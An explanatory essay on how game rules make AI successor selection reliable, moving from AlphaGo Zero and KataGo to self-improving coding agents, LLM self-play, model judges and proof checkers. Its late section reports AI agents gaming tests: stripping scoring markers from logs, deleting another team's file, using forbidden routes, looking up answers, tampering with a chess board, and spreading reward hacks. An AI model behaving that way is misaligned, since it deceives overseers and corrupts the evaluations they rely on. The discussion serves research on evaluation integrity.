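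Tseng and colleagues have a more exact term for what KataGo lacks, calling a system "human-robust" if there is no point at which a person of ordinary skill could take over and consistently get a much better result on purpose. An all-knowing observer chooses when the person steps in, but the person doesn't know what will happen. KataGo is not human-robust, because an amateur who took over at the right moment could capture the small group inside the ring and save the game almost every time. A program can therefore be superhuman on average and still make losing mistakes that an amateur would avoid.

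### How far from perfect

Directly measuring how close a program is to perfect play requires positions whose correct result is known. The program's win rate and known weaknesses don't measure this distance.

Chess has many such positions when few pieces remain. A computer can work backwards from every possible checkmate. A position is a win if the player to move can reach a position that is lost for the opponent, and a loss if every legal move leads to a position that is won for the opponent. The computer applies these rules repeatedly until nothing changes, and the remaining positions are draws. The resulting endgame tables give the correct result for every position with up to seven pieces, counting the kings.

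In *On the Road to Perfection?*, Haque, Wei and Müller (2021) compared the moves of the AlphaZero-style chess program Leela Chess Zero with endgame tablebases. A move counts as an error if it worsens the result that perfect play would give, for instance by turning a win into a draw. Leela Chess Zero made such errors even though it is far stronger than any human player.

A gating match can easily miss such errors. If the champion and the candidate both fail to win the same kind of ending, they will draw those games whichever side has the advantage, and the score will stay level. The tables reveal the error even if no opponent punishes it.

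The number of errors a program makes in a set of endgame positions does not measure how exploitable it is. Many of the positions in the tables hardly ever arise in real games, and an opponent can profit from an error only by steering the game towards it. A program with many errors in rare endings might therefore be hard to beat in practice. KataGo's trouble with rings of stones shows that one kind of error can be enough to lose almost every game if an opponent can bring it about reliably.

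Hex allows programs to be compared with perfect play over whole games. Two players take turns placing stones on a board of hexagons, and each tries to connect a pair of opposite sides. There are no draws, and the first player can always win with perfect play. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) trained AlphaZero-style programs on small Hex boards, up to nine by nine, where a perfect opponent is available. With that opponent's Elo rating fixed at 0, every other rating measures distance from perfect play.

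Suppose a program plays many games against a perfect opponent, and they take turns going first. The program loses every game in which it goes second. When it goes first, it wins only if it never makes a losing mistake. If it manages that 60% of the time, its overall score is 30%, for a rating of −147. A program that never made a losing mistake when going first would score 50% and have a rating of 0. That is the highest possible rating on this scale, whereas ratings from self-play can keep rising as each version beats the last.

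A rating of this kind still depends partly on which perfect player is used. In a lost position every move is equally correct, because none can change the result against perfect play. One perfect player might therefore set difficult traps while another makes the win easy, and an imperfect program would score better against the second.

Jones also found that the performance a program can reach with a fixed amount of computing falls predictably as the board gets larger. A program that is almost perfect on a small board may therefore be far from perfect on a bigger one after the same amount of training. A gating match would not show this, because the candidate and the champion could be equally far from perfect and split their games evenly.

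## What the rules of a game supply to the test

A gating match can miss errors that the champion and the candidate share, but it seldom credits a game to the wrong player. The rules decide who won, whatever either program estimated during play, which makes the result an external ground truth. That term covers several separate conditions, and a test can meet some of them without the others:

| Condition | What it does in AlphaGo Zero's gating match |
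|---|---|
| Every finished game has a verdict | 400 games produce 400 results |
| The players cannot influence the verdict except by playing | A candidate can raise its score only by winning |
| An exact simulator | Every move has its correct effect, both in the match and in each player's search |
| Quick, cheap repetition | Luck largely averages out over 400 games |
| One fixed goal on one scale | The match reduces to a single win rate |
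| A suitable opponent is always available | The win rate stays near one half, where a match measures strength best |
| The test is the task itself | A program that wins the match has done what its developers want it to do |

### What DeepMind gave AlphaGo Zero

Silver and colleagues list everything AlphaGo Zero knew about Go before training. Anyone who wanted the program to learn a different game would have to replace these four items:

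1. **The rules.** The program had perfect knowledge of them, including which moves are legal in each position. Its search used them to work out the position after each move and to score finished games. A game ended when both players passed, or after 722 moves, twice the number of points on the board.
2. **A scoring method.** Self-play and search used Tromp–Taylor scoring.
3. **The shape of the board.** The network took its input as a 19-by-19 grid.
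4. **Symmetry.** Rotating or reflecting a position does not change its value. Nor does swapping the colours, apart from komi, White's compensation for moving second.

The grid and the symmetries make learning easier, but the rules and the scoring method determine who won. The rules and scoring also make several of the other conditions easy to meet. Once the rules are written as a program, a computer can play as many games as its owner can pay for. AlphaGo Zero's three-day run averaged about 19 games a second. Silver and colleagues report that AlphaZero played 44 million training games of chess in nine hours, or about 1,360 a second.

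Opponents are also easy to get, because a developer with one program can play it against a copy of itself or a past version, and so always has an opponent of about the right strength.

### Deciding who has won

Even in Go, DeepMind had to ensure that every game had a result. Under human scoring, the players must agree which stones are dead, meaning that the opponent could capture them at any time. If both players pass while a few black stones sit inside White's territory, they may disagree about whether those stones are dead. In a complicated position, knowing the rules isn't enough to settle the disagreement, and a strong player has to judge who is right.

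The Tromp–Taylor rules avoid the problem. John Tromp and Bill Taylor set them out as ten short rules in *The game of Go*. An empty point "reaches" a colour if a path of neighbouring empty points leads from it to a stone of that colour. A player's score is the number of their stones on the board plus the number of empty points that reach only their colour. A computer can work out this score for any position.

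Under these rules the black stones count as alive until White captures them. Capturing them at the end of a game takes time but loses White no points, because a white stone in White's own territory is worth the same one point as an empty intersection there. Tromp and Taylor treat the removal of dead stones by agreement as a "practical shortcut" for people and keep it out of the main rules.

DeepMind scored all its evaluation and tournament games by Chinese rules instead. The two methods give the same winner once the players have captured every dead stone. If they stop earlier, the winner can depend on the method, which the passing trick against KataGo exploited.

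The limit of 722 moves also helps ensure that each game produces a result. Go's rules forbid any move that recreates an earlier position of the whole board, so a game has to end eventually, but two untrained programs could go on capturing each other's stones for a very long time. AlphaZero's training had similar limits. Go games that ran too long were scored as they stood, while chess and shogi games were declared drawn. Some versions of Go's repetition rule instead allow positions to repeat and the game to end with no result, so Wu trained KataGo's network to predict "no result" as well as a win or a loss.

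If one game in five had no result for reasons unrelated to the play, the match would only need to be a quarter longer to produce as many results. The problem is worse when a player can choose which games to leave unfinished. A candidate that would lose 60% of its games, but can prolong half of those losses indefinitely, wins 40 games for every 30 it loses. That is 57% of the finished games, and the candidate would pass AlphaGo Zero's gate about four times in five if the match continued until 400 games had finished. Playing more games would only measure the misleading 57% more precisely. If unfinished games counted as draws, the candidate would still score 55%. Scoring the board as it stands at the move limit, as DeepMind did in Go, removes most of the benefit of stalling.

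### When a player's estimate ends the game

When a player resigns, its own judgement decides the result instead of the rules. DeepMind did not allow resignation in a tenth of AlphaGo Zero's self-play games, and used those games to keep wrongful resignations below 5%. Only the other 90% could end in resignation, so at most 4.5% of all games could have the wrong result for this reason. Each iteration of 25,000 games included about 2,500 without resignation, enough to measure the error rate to within about one percentage point.

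The audit can miss mistaken resignations because the same program plays out the games. If the program would resign a position that a better player would win, and then loses when it has to play on, the audit counts the resignation as correct. The audit therefore checks the program's estimates against the results of its own play rather than against perfect play.

Tian and colleagues found premature resignations in ELF OpenGo, which reinforced the error that caused them. *Mobile Networks for Computer Go* (2020) reports that small networks could not learn to predict the winner from Leela Zero's games but could from ELF OpenGo's. Leela Zero may have resigned long before the end, in positions that are hard to judge, but this is a guess. The paper also describes ELF OpenGo as the weaker program, whose games contained easier positions, and that could also explain the difference.

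Wu avoided the problem by having KataGo play every self-play game to the end. When the losing side's estimated chance of winning has stayed below 5% for five turns, KataGo searches less on each move and records fewer of the positions for training. Wu found that this takes only slightly more computation than resigning and gives "cleaner and less biased training targets".

Resigning a winnable game does less harm in a match than in training. In a match it hurts only the program's own score, as any other blunder would, but in training it gives every position in the game a false label. In AlphaZero's matches, Stockfish and Elmo resigned after ten consecutive moves on which they evaluated their position as at least nine pawns behind, and AlphaZero resigned when it estimated its chances at 5%.

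KataGo's gating matches allow resignation only when both networks have put the losing side's chances below 5% for five turns. One network's mistake therefore cannot end a game unless the other network shares it. If both wrongly evaluate a large ring of stones as safe, the game may end before further play reveals the error.

### MuZero and the learned simulator

AlphaGo Zero uses an exact simulator to run the real games and to let each player look ahead. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) describes MuZero, a DeepMind program that still uses an exact simulator to run the games but not to look ahead.

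AlphaZero's search uses the rules to determine the position after a move, the legal moves there, and whether the game has ended and who won. MuZero replaces all three uses with a neural network. The network turns the board into a list of numbers, and for each move the search tries, it produces a new list along with estimates of the best next moves and the likely result. These lists need not describe a real board, because training changes the network only to make its predictions of moves, values and rewards more accurate.

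MuZero's search can include illegal moves or continue past the end of the game. MuZero quickly learns not to predict moves that never occur in its training games, and it learns to predict the same value for every step after the end. The environment still supplies the list of legal moves when MuZero chooses its actual move on the board, and it supplies the true result as a final reward of −1, 0 or +1.

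With 800 simulations per move for both players, MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it in Go. Its Go model stayed reliable in searches of up to ten seconds per move, although it had trained on searches of a tenth of a second. In Atari games, longer searches helped much less, and the gains stopped at about 100 simulations. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest this was because the model was less accurate for Atari.

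Schrittwieser and colleagues say that MuZero plays without any knowledge of the rules. Its search works without them, but they governed every game it learned from and the real games against AlphaZero that produced its ratings. A player whose model is wrong tends to choose worse moves and lose, and training on the true results can correct the model, so the player can plan without an exact simulator.

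A match played entirely inside the learned model would be much less trustworthy than one played under the game's actual rules. If the model allowed an illegal recapture, a candidate that relied on it would win games that it would lose on a real board. Playing more games inside the model would not correct this, because they would all allow the same illegal move.

### The champion as referee

Suppose the champion's own estimate of the position after 150 moves decides the winner, instead of a count of the board. The candidate would win 60% of the games if they continued to the end. In a quarter of those wins, it is ahead for reasons that the champion's network misjudges, so those games count as wins for the champion. The candidate's recorded score is then 45%, and its chance of passing the gate falls from 98% to about one in 50,000.

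A longer match would make the problem worse, because the score would settle closer to 45%. The errors also affect the most important wins, because a candidate that improves by learning something the champion hasn't will win many of its games in positions the champion misjudges. KataGo rated its winning chances so highly in its games against the ring adversary that, as referee, it would have scored most of its losses as wins.

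Random mistakes by the referee do far less damage than mistakes that favour one side, because playing more games can make up only for random ones. If the referee names the wrong winner in 10% of games, whoever is playing, a candidate that should win 60% of its games records 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 58%. An error rate of e shrinks any lead over 50% by a factor of 1 − 2e, so detecting a small lead takes 1 / (1 − 2e)² times as many games, or about 56% more when e is 10%.

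The sceptics are right when the champion program's own evaluation is the only test of a candidate, because that test can easily reject a better player. Counting the stones at the end of a game gives a result that doesn't depend on the champion's evaluation.

### A player that can alter the scoreboard

Suppose instead that the rules decide every game correctly, but the candidate can edit the file that stores the results. It wins only 40% of its games but records a third of its losses as wins. Its recorded score is therefore 60%, and it passes the gate 98% of the time. Playing more games would again only give a more precise estimate of the wrong figure.

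Repeated selection makes this worse. A candidate that alters half its losses would score 70%, so the gate would favour programs best at altering results. Training would also suffer, because the network learns from the recorded results and would come to value positions from which it can change the record, whether or not they are good positions in Go.

Checking the record works much better than playing more games. The candidate changed the result in 20% of all games. If the organisers keep the moves somewhere the players cannot reach, they can replay 20 randomly chosen games and find at least one false result about 99% of the time. A candidate that altered only one game in 100 would escape the same check about 82% of the time, but it would gain much less from cheating.

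AlphaGo Zero had no such opportunity, because its only output in a game was a move, and separate software applied the move and counted the score. Mahoney worried about this kind of opportunity when he imagined a copy that kills its opponent after losing its queen. A game's rules determine who has won in a given position, but they cannot stop somebody from tampering with the board. Tromp and Taylor leave clocks, disturbances and unfair advice to a further set of rules, which they call "rules about playing the game", a phrase borrowed from Barry Phease. In a computer match, the programmers who connect the players to the board have to supply those rules.

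### A game that lasts ten years

If a game of Go took ten years, its result would be just as reliable. With enough computers, a developer could play all 400 games of a gating match at once, and the chance of a checkpoint passing by luck would still be 2%. But the match would take ten years. AlphaGo Zero's evaluator tested about 700 checkpoints in three days. At ten years each, testing that many one after another would take 7,000 years.

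Playing on more boards at once would reduce the effect of luck, but the first result would not arrive any sooner. The developer could keep training during a match, but training also needs finished games, so there would be nothing new to learn from for the first ten years.

Each of the obvious shortcuts gives up another condition. If the developer stops a game after one year and estimates the winner, the result again depends on some player's judgement. A faster game on a smaller board still gives an exact result, but the test is then no longer the task itself. The developer could check either shortcut against full games, but would still have to wait ten years for those to finish.

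### Two scores with no common scale

Video compression has two conflicting goals, high picture quality and a small file. In *MuZero with Self-competition for Rate Control in VP9 Video Compression*, Mandhane, Zhernov and colleagues (2022) turned this trade-off into something like a game against the program's own past results. Their version of MuZero chooses how strongly to compress each frame. It scores +1 if the result beats a running average of its earlier attempts at the same video with the same size limit, and −1 if it doesn't.

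To get a single winner, the researchers had to decide which goal to compare first:

- If both the new attempt and the past average stay within the size limit, the one with the higher quality wins.
- Otherwise, the one that exceeds the limit by less wins.

Suppose the new attempt has better quality than the past average but slightly exceeds the size limit, while the average stays within it. The new attempt loses under these rules, though it would win if quality came first. Compressing the video again would measure size and quality more precisely, but it could not show which should come first. The researchers put the size limit first because they wanted the best quality within it. With that goal, their program made files 6.28% smaller on average than the standard method at equal quality, over 3,062 clips.

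The rules of Go count a half-point win as a full win, which avoids a similar problem of how to weigh the margin of victory against the win. Wu wanted KataGo to take the margin into account too, so that it would be more useful to people analysing their games. The rules give no value for a point of margin, so he chose a weight himself, starting at 0.5 and later lowering it to 0.4. KataGo's gate still counts only wins.

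### The wrong opponent or the wrong test

A candidate that would win 55% of its games against the champion needs about 400 games against it for its lead to equal two standard errors. Suppose instead that both programs can only play a novice, whom the champion beats 99% of the time. If Elo's formula holds, the candidate beats the novice 99.2% of the time, and each program would need about 22,000 games for the difference to equal two standard errors. More games would not help if the only available opponent never lost, because both programs would score zero.

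A test can also cover only part of the task. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) uses specialised programs to solve Go problems about whether a group of stones can survive. Like chess endgame tables, the solutions are exact and can reveal errors that a match would miss. But if 400 such problems replaced the gating match, a candidate that solved more of them but played worse openings would pass. Adding another 4,000 problems would not reveal the weakness unless they also covered the rest of the game.

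Even AlphaGo Zero's gate differed slightly from the task. It used much shorter searches than the program's matches against AlphaGo Lee and AlphaGo Master, and only one opponent. But a win in the gate was a win at Go, so the gate tested the task much more directly than most benchmarks test the work people want AI systems to do.

Rohrer's *What we might look for in an AGI benchmark* proposes seven qualities for an ideal test of general AI: fitness, breadth, specificity, low cost, simplicity, range and task focus. A Go match is simple and costs little, but it has almost no breadth. That is a serious fault in a test of general ability, but not in a test of Go programs, which only need to play Go.

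### Sutton's verification principle

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (in which programs learn from rewards), argued in *Verification, The Key to AI* (2001) that checking is the central problem of AI. He wrote that a successful AI must be able to tell for itself whether it is working correctly. Otherwise people have to find and fix its errors, and the system cannot grow beyond what they can monitor. His principle is that an AI system can create and maintain knowledge only as far as it can verify that knowledge itself.

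According to Sutton, Deep Blue checked its choice of move by searching ahead but never assessed its formula for scoring positions, which came from people. TD-Gammon assessed and improved its own scoring. Hardly any planning program checked its assumptions about what its actions would do. Programmers can enter the effects of every chess move correctly, but they can't do the same for ordinary life. Sutton's example is taking a bagel to a colleague's office without knowing whether she will be there. He had written in a note the day before that a fact can be short to state but very complex to verify, such as "there is a book on the table".

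AlphaGo Zero fits the principle well because it tested its value estimates against the results of millions of games, without needing a person to correct them. MuZero also learns to predict what its moves lead to, and tests those predictions too. AlphaZero's success without a gate is consistent with the principle, which requires a program to check its knowledge but not to do so through a match between champion and candidate.

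A system can run its own checks, as AlphaGo Zero did, but what it checks against has to be independent of the belief being tested. The champion acting as referee can check every game without human help, but it still rejects the better player. Deep Blue's search had a milder form of the same weakness. It confirmed that a move led to a position with a high score, but if the scoring formula was wrong, it could confirm a bad move.

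A program that can check its evaluations won't necessarily check all of them. KataGo could have tested its evaluations of large rings of stones at any time by playing the positions out, but self-play rarely led it to do so. In video compression, verification can show which file is smaller, but people have to decide whether size should come before quality.

AlphaGo Zero also relied on the rules of the game, which it never verified. If DeepMind had made a mistake in the scoring code, the program would have learned to win the wrong game, and its gating matches would still have shown steady progress. Sutton warned programmers, "Never program anything bigger than your head", and the Tromp–Taylor rules are short enough for a person to check by hand.

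## Accepting successors where no rules decide the result

No rules as short as Tromp and Taylor's Go rules decide whether one AI system is better than another at building AI systems. In October 2017, the month DeepMind published AlphaGo Zero, two people who had long argued about self-improving AI disagreed about what the program's success implied for broader systems.

### Yudkowsky and Hanson on AlphaGo Zero

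Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson argued about "foom", a rise in one AI system's abilities so fast that the system overtakes the rest of the world. Hanson expected AI to advance through a large economy of companies, each contributing specialised parts and knowledge. Yudkowsky expected a better basic design to matter much more.

In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, Yudkowsky counted AlphaGo Zero as evidence for his side. DeepMind had discarded centuries of human Go knowledge and got a stronger player with a simpler design than its predecessor's. In about two years, computer Go had gone from no threat to professionals to far beyond them, although no program had redesigned itself. Yudkowsky concluded that progress can look like foom even without self-improvement. He granted that Go is "a closed system allowing for self-play" and that AlphaGo Zero is not a general AI, but pointed out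 that people had needed centuries to learn the same closed system.

Hanson replied that programmers already had many simple tools that beat people at specific tasks, such as sorting a list or fitting a line to data. These tools had not brought general AI close, because most real problems need complicated combinations of them, and most of the effort goes into managing that complexity. He considered AlphaGo Zero one more such tool, and thought the complexity of systems that are already broad, such as the human brain, would be better evidence about general AI.

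Both arguments concern speed and complexity. AlphaGo Zero could learn in three days only because its games were quick and took little compute. Yudkowsky anticipated a reply like this, that some facts about the wider world are slow to learn however fast an AI thinks. He suggested writing that assumption down and watching for evidence against it. Large language models have since fitted neither view of complexity neatly. They are broad and fairly uniform in design, but they learn from an enormous amount of human writing.

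The rules of Go make it easy to tell that a successor is better. Neither man discussed how to tell this, but their views affect how many tests it would take. If a broad system consists of many parts for different jobs, as Hanson expected, accepting a successor takes many tests, and somebody has to decide how much each one counts. If one change to the basic design improves nearly everything, a few tests might be enough.

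### Coding agents that rewrite themselves

One way to accept a successor without a match is to require a proof. In *Goedel Machines*, Jürgen Schmidhuber describes a program that may rewrite any part of itself, including the part that searches for proofs, once it has proved that the rewrite will help it reach its goal. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) replace the proof with a test, pointing out that such proofs are impossible in practice. For instance, whether an extra tool helps a coding assistant depends on how its language model happens to use the tool.

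Their system works on a coding agent, which is a language model together with the program that gives it tools and instructions. The model stays fixed, and the agent edits the program around it. The first agent could do little more than run commands and view or overwrite files. Each iteration then has four steps:

1. The system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents. It favours agents with high scores and few children, but every agent has some chance.
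2. The parent reads the logs of its own test runs, proposes a new feature and writes it into a copy of its code.
3. The resulting child attempts tasks from a coding benchmark.
4. If the child still works and can still edit code, it joins the archive, however low its score.

The main benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, consists of real problems from software projects. Prewritten tests determine whether an agent has solved each problem, much as the rules of a game determine who has won. After 80 iterations, the best agent solved 50% of the tasks, compared with 20% for the first agent. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%.

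Testing was slow and expensive. A run took about two weeks and produced roughly six new agents a day, while AlphaGo Zero's evaluator tested more than 200 checkpoints a day. Zhang and colleagues therefore tested agents in stages on SWE-bench. Each new agent got 10 tasks, those that could still edit code got 50 more, and only the top scorers went on to 200.

The third stage matters because picking the best of many noisy scores favours lucky agents. If 80 equally good agents each had a 40% chance of solving any task, the luckiest would score about 55% on 60 tasks. Luck matters less if the agents always solve some tasks and never solve others. With 200 tasks, the standard error of a 50% score is about 3.5 percentage points, so luck cannot explain the rise from 20% to 50%.

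Results on tasks not used for selection are better evidence of general coding skill. The best agent from the SWE-bench run scored 28.9% on Polyglot, about twice the first agent's score. The best agent from the Polyglot run scored 24.5% on SWE-bench against the first agent's 20.0%, a difference small enough to be luck. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the language model with the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the SWE-bench agent scored 59.5% and the first agent 19.0%. So most of the improvement did not come from tricks that work on only one benchmark or with one model.

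Two further runs each left out part of the method. In one, the original agent made every change, and progress soon tapered off. This is some evidence that later agents had become better at improving agents as well as at ordinary coding. The other had no archive, so each new agent came from the latest working version. One bad change then made later improvements harder.

AlphaZero always continued from its latest network and kept improving, probably because its training procedure stays the same however badly the network plays. Selection probably matters more for a system that makes its own changes. For example, a coding agent that damages its own editing tool has to repair it with the damaged tool.

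Selection can also be too strict. The best SWE-bench agent descended from two agents that had scored lower than their parents, so a gate that required every child to beat its parent would have ended the line at the first of them. SICA, another system in the survey *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026), is closer to AlphaGo Zero's arrangement of champion and candidate, because its best-scoring agent so far makes the next edit.

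### Whether a high score predicts good descendants

Choosing parents by their scores assumes that an agent good at coding tasks is also good at improving coding agents, which Zhang and colleagues call a key assumption of their method. *Hyperagents* (2026), which describes a successor to their system, treats this assumption as a limitation and lets agents also rewrite the procedure that proposes changes. AlphaGo Zero's gate relied on a similar assumption, that the stronger player also produces better training games, but the finished program only had to win at Go.

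In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026) tested the assumption by running three self-improvement methods and then comparing the rating each method gave an agent with the best score any of that agent's descendants reached. A correlation of 1 would mean the rating predicted that score perfectly, and 0 would mean it was no help.

| Method | What it rates an agent by | SWE-bench Verified, 60 tasks | Polyglot |
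|---|---|---|---|
| SICA | Its own score | 0.44 | 0.27 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Its own score | 0.29 | 0.38 |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | Its own and its descendants' results | 0.78 | 0.63 |

An agent's score is weak evidence of how well its best descendant will score. The correlation between the two scores is 0.29, so an agent one standard deviation above average will typically have a best descendant only 0.29 standard deviations above average.

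The Huxley-Gödel Machine rates an agent by its clade, a biologist's term for an ancestor and all its descendants:

rating of a = tasks solved by a's clade / tasks attempted by a's clade

Suppose agent A solved 5 of 10 tasks and its two children solved 3 and 2. Its rating is 10/30, or 33%. Agent B solved only 4 of 10, but its children solved 5 and 6, so its rating is 15/30, or 50%. Going by the agents' own scores, A would be the better parent, but the clade rating favours B. To choose the next parent, the method draws a random value from the plausible range for each agent's rating and picks the highest. Agents with few results have wide ranges, so they still get chances. (For the table, the researchers left out of each rating the agent's own results and the branch containing its best descendant, because including that branch would have made the prediction circular.)

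The low correlations probably overstate how much coding skill and self-improvement skill differ. An agent's own score comes from few tasks, and a noisy score would predict poorly even if the two skills were identical. The clade rating pools more results, so it is less noisy. The methods also give more children to the agents they rate highly, so those agents have more chances of a lucky descendant.

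The Huxley-Gödel Machine, the Darwin Gödel Machine and SICA were compared directly, each starting from an agent that solved 24 of 60 SWE-bench tasks and each given 800 task attempts. The Huxley-Gödel Machine's best agent solved 34 tasks, the Darwin Gödel Machine's solved 32, and SICA's solved 30, though SICA ran into repeated errors partway through. A lead of two tasks could easily be luck. The Huxley-Gödel Machine's saving in computing is clearer. It used 517 processor-hours, compared with 1,231 for the Darwin Gödel Machine, though some of the saving comes from running more of the work in parallel.

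A larger run, with 8,000 attempts on all 500 tasks, raised the score from 53.2% to 61.4%. Wang and colleagues then tested the resulting agent on tasks from a related benchmark that the search had not used. It solved 40.1% of them, while its first ancestor solved 34.8%. A leading agent designed by people solved 39.6% with the same language model, which works out to one fewer of the 207 tasks.

The researchers also prove that a system that knew exactly how good each agent's clade would eventually become could make the same decisions as Schmidhuber's proof-searching machine. The theorem assumes that only the final agent's score matters and that tests can be repeated under the same conditions. These assumptions are reasonable for a coding benchmark, but not for a system that has to do useful work in the world while it changes itself.

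The winner of a Go match is known when the last game ends, but how good an agent is as a parent only becomes clear after it has had children and somebody has tested them. The most relevant result therefore comes several generations after the decision to accept the agent.

### Language models that play themselves

Self-play can also train the language model itself. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SPIRAL*, had models play noughts and crosses, a very small form of poker called Kuhn poker, and a simple negotiation game. One model plays both sides, and the rules give each side a result of +1, 0 or −1. Because one side may have an advantage, training compares each result R with a running average b for that game and that side:

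A = R − b

If the first player in noughts and crosses averages +0.4, subtracting that average makes a win count as 0.6 and a loss as −1.4, so an unexpected loss changes the model more than an expected win. Without this subtraction, the models stopped writing out their reasoning after about 200 training steps.

Training on all three games raised the average score of a small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, from 34.0% to 44.5% on eight tests of mathematics and other reasoning. Training on Kuhn poker alone raised it to 43.4%, while imitating 25,000 games by a larger model raised it only to 39.7%. However, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which had already been trained to follow instructions, gained only 2.0 points. Some of the larger gains may therefore come from a base model learning to lay out and finish its answers rather than from better reasoning.

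The model's win rate could not show any of this progress, because a model that plays itself has an average result of zero however strong it becomes. Liu and colleagues needed tests with known answers to find out whether it had improved. The games' rules provided reliable results for training, but winning was only a means to better reasoning, and those results cannot show whether the model's reasoning has improved.

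Absolute Zero, another system from 2025, has a model set itself coding tasks and checks its answers by running code. If the task is to predict what a short program will print, the computer runs the program and compares its output with the prediction. This is close to Mahoney's proposal that parent and child set each other problems with solutions that are easy to check. Running the code checks each answer exactly, but it doesn't show whether the tasks are worth learning from. A model that set itself thousands of additions would learn very little, even if every answer was checked correctly.

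Many tasks, such as writing a useful summary, have no rules or code to decide the result, and developers often have a language model grade it. This can again make the champion the referee. Suppose a champion answers 50 of 100 questions correctly, and a candidate answers the same 50 and ten more. Graded with an answer key, the candidate leads 60 to 50. If the champion instead grades by comparing each answer with its own, it marks the candidate wrong on the ten questions where the candidate improved.

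A model judge can do better when an answer is easier to check than to find, for example because the candidate shows its working. A judge can also be useful without making the final decision. The Darwin Gödel Machine found that it could improve an agent by having it attempt a task several times and use a language model to choose the best attempt. The benchmark's tests then determined whether the chosen attempt was correct, so an agent with a poor judge got a low score. The system was in effect selecting its model judges using tests that did not depend on the judges' opinions.

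### Proof checkers as referees

In formal mathematics, a proof checker can take the place of a game's rules. In a language such as Lean, each step of a proof must follow from earlier ones by fixed rules of logic. A small program checks every step and rejects any proof with a gap, however persuasive it seems. The check does not require knowing why the proof works or how anybody found it, so a person who cannot follow a thousand-page proof can still know that it is valid, just as a beginner can know who won a game of Go.

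Two provers could play something like a gating match by attempting the same 400 statements. If the candidate proves 30 that the champion cannot, and the champion proves 15 that the candidate cannot, the candidate's lead is a little over two standard errors. Statements that both prove or both fail to prove are like drawn games. In Go, self-play automatically provides an opponent of the right strength, but for provers somebody has to find statements of the right difficulty. The checker also confirms only that a proof is valid for the statement as written. If a person translates a conjecture into Lean incorrectly, a valid proof may establish something trivial. Schmidhuber's machine would have the same difficulty, since it could only prove that a rewrite serves the goal as its designers had written it down.

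### When agents game the test

Zhang and colleagues also used the Darwin Gödel Machine to stop agents from inventing tool use, where the language model writes a command and its supposed output without running anything. Their scoring program put markers in the log whenever an agent really used a tool, and looked for text in which the model had imitated the markers. One agent reached the maximum score of 2.0 after two changes, by removing the markers from the log. It still invented tool use, but the scoring program could no longer detect it. Another agent that had made real progress scored 1.67, so a system that kept only the highest-scoring agent would have chosen the one that removed the markers.

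The researchers had hidden the scoring code from the agents, which made this kind of cheating less common, but the agent could still alter the log that the code relied on.

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company launched in December 2026, measures how often current models cheat on ordinary tasks, as the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The rate was 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, gives rates of 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. With only 25 scenarios, small differences mean little. The plausible range for Opus 5.5 is 1.2% to 7.8%, still far below the rates for Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash.

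Different kinds of cheating exploit the absence of different conditions that a Go match meets:

| What the agent does | Example | What a Go match has and the test lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Interferes with the scoring | Removing the markers that a scoring program looks for | Players who can affect the result only by playing |
| Meets the stated goal in a way that defeats its purpose | Freeing space in a shared store by deleting a file that another team is using | A result that is the whole goal |
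| Breaks a rule that nothing enforces | Reaching the target of a security exercise by a forbidden route | Software that refuses illegal moves |
| Gets hold of the answer | Finding information that a real user would not have | No answer to look up |

The file deletion comes from one of Gray Swan's scenarios. The forbidden routes come from British government tests in which models look for hidden strings of text by breaking into simulated computers. A string is either right or wrong, so the scoring is exact, but an agent can find it without the skill the test is meant to measure. All five models tried to cheat, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, and GPT-5.4's rate was 14.1%. UK AISI, which ran the tests, reports in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* that it has found cheating in all its evaluations of what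 models can do.

Agents can also look up answers on SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark that both Gödel machines used. NIST, the US standards agency, gives an example of agents there using information they were not supposed to have. Even in chess, the rules don't protect the result if a player can alter the board directly. *You cannot allow an AI to break the law* (Ward, 2026) describes an experiment in which OpenAI's o3 could not beat Stockfish fairly and tampered with the game instead.

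A longer test would not correct these errors, just as it would not correct for a Go program that edits the results file. If a self-improving system accepts an agent that cheats, the agent's descendants inherit whatever code made the cheating possible.

Cheating can also spread by example. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, in which agents could see their teammates' earlier work. When agents knew that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated before any earlier work was available, and 94% of those who saw a teammate's cheat accepted also cheated. In an experiment where an AI reviewer rejected the cheat, 34% of agents still cheated afterwards. Rejecting a cheat may therefore not stop it from spreading if other agents can still read the rejected work. This could be a problem for self-improving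 systems that keep a shared record of past attempts.

### From games to general self-improvement

Someone who thinks that the game cases carry over to AI research could argue as follows:

1. A judge can reliably pick the better of two systems without understanding either, as long as the results do not depend on the judge and neither system can tamper with them.
2. Much of the work of improving AI systems has results of this kind. A program runs faster or it does not, and a training method reaches a given accuracy with less computing or it does not.
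3. A system that is better at this work will build better successors.
4. Therefore a system can accept a series of successors, each better at improving AI than the last, without understanding why they are better.

The game cases strongly support the first premise but do not support the other two, which are about AI research. The Darwin Gödel Machine is some evidence for the third, because progress tapered off when the original agent had to make every change. The correlations for the Huxley-Gödel Machine suggest that doing the work well is linked to building good successors, but only loosely.

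The best reply does not claim, as Mahoney did, that only an equally intelligent judge can recognise a more intelligent system:

1. General ability includes work with results that come late, depend on opinion or happen only once, such as choosing a line of research or deciding whether a system is safe to release.
2. A quick test of a general successor therefore measures something that usually goes with general ability, but is not the same thing.
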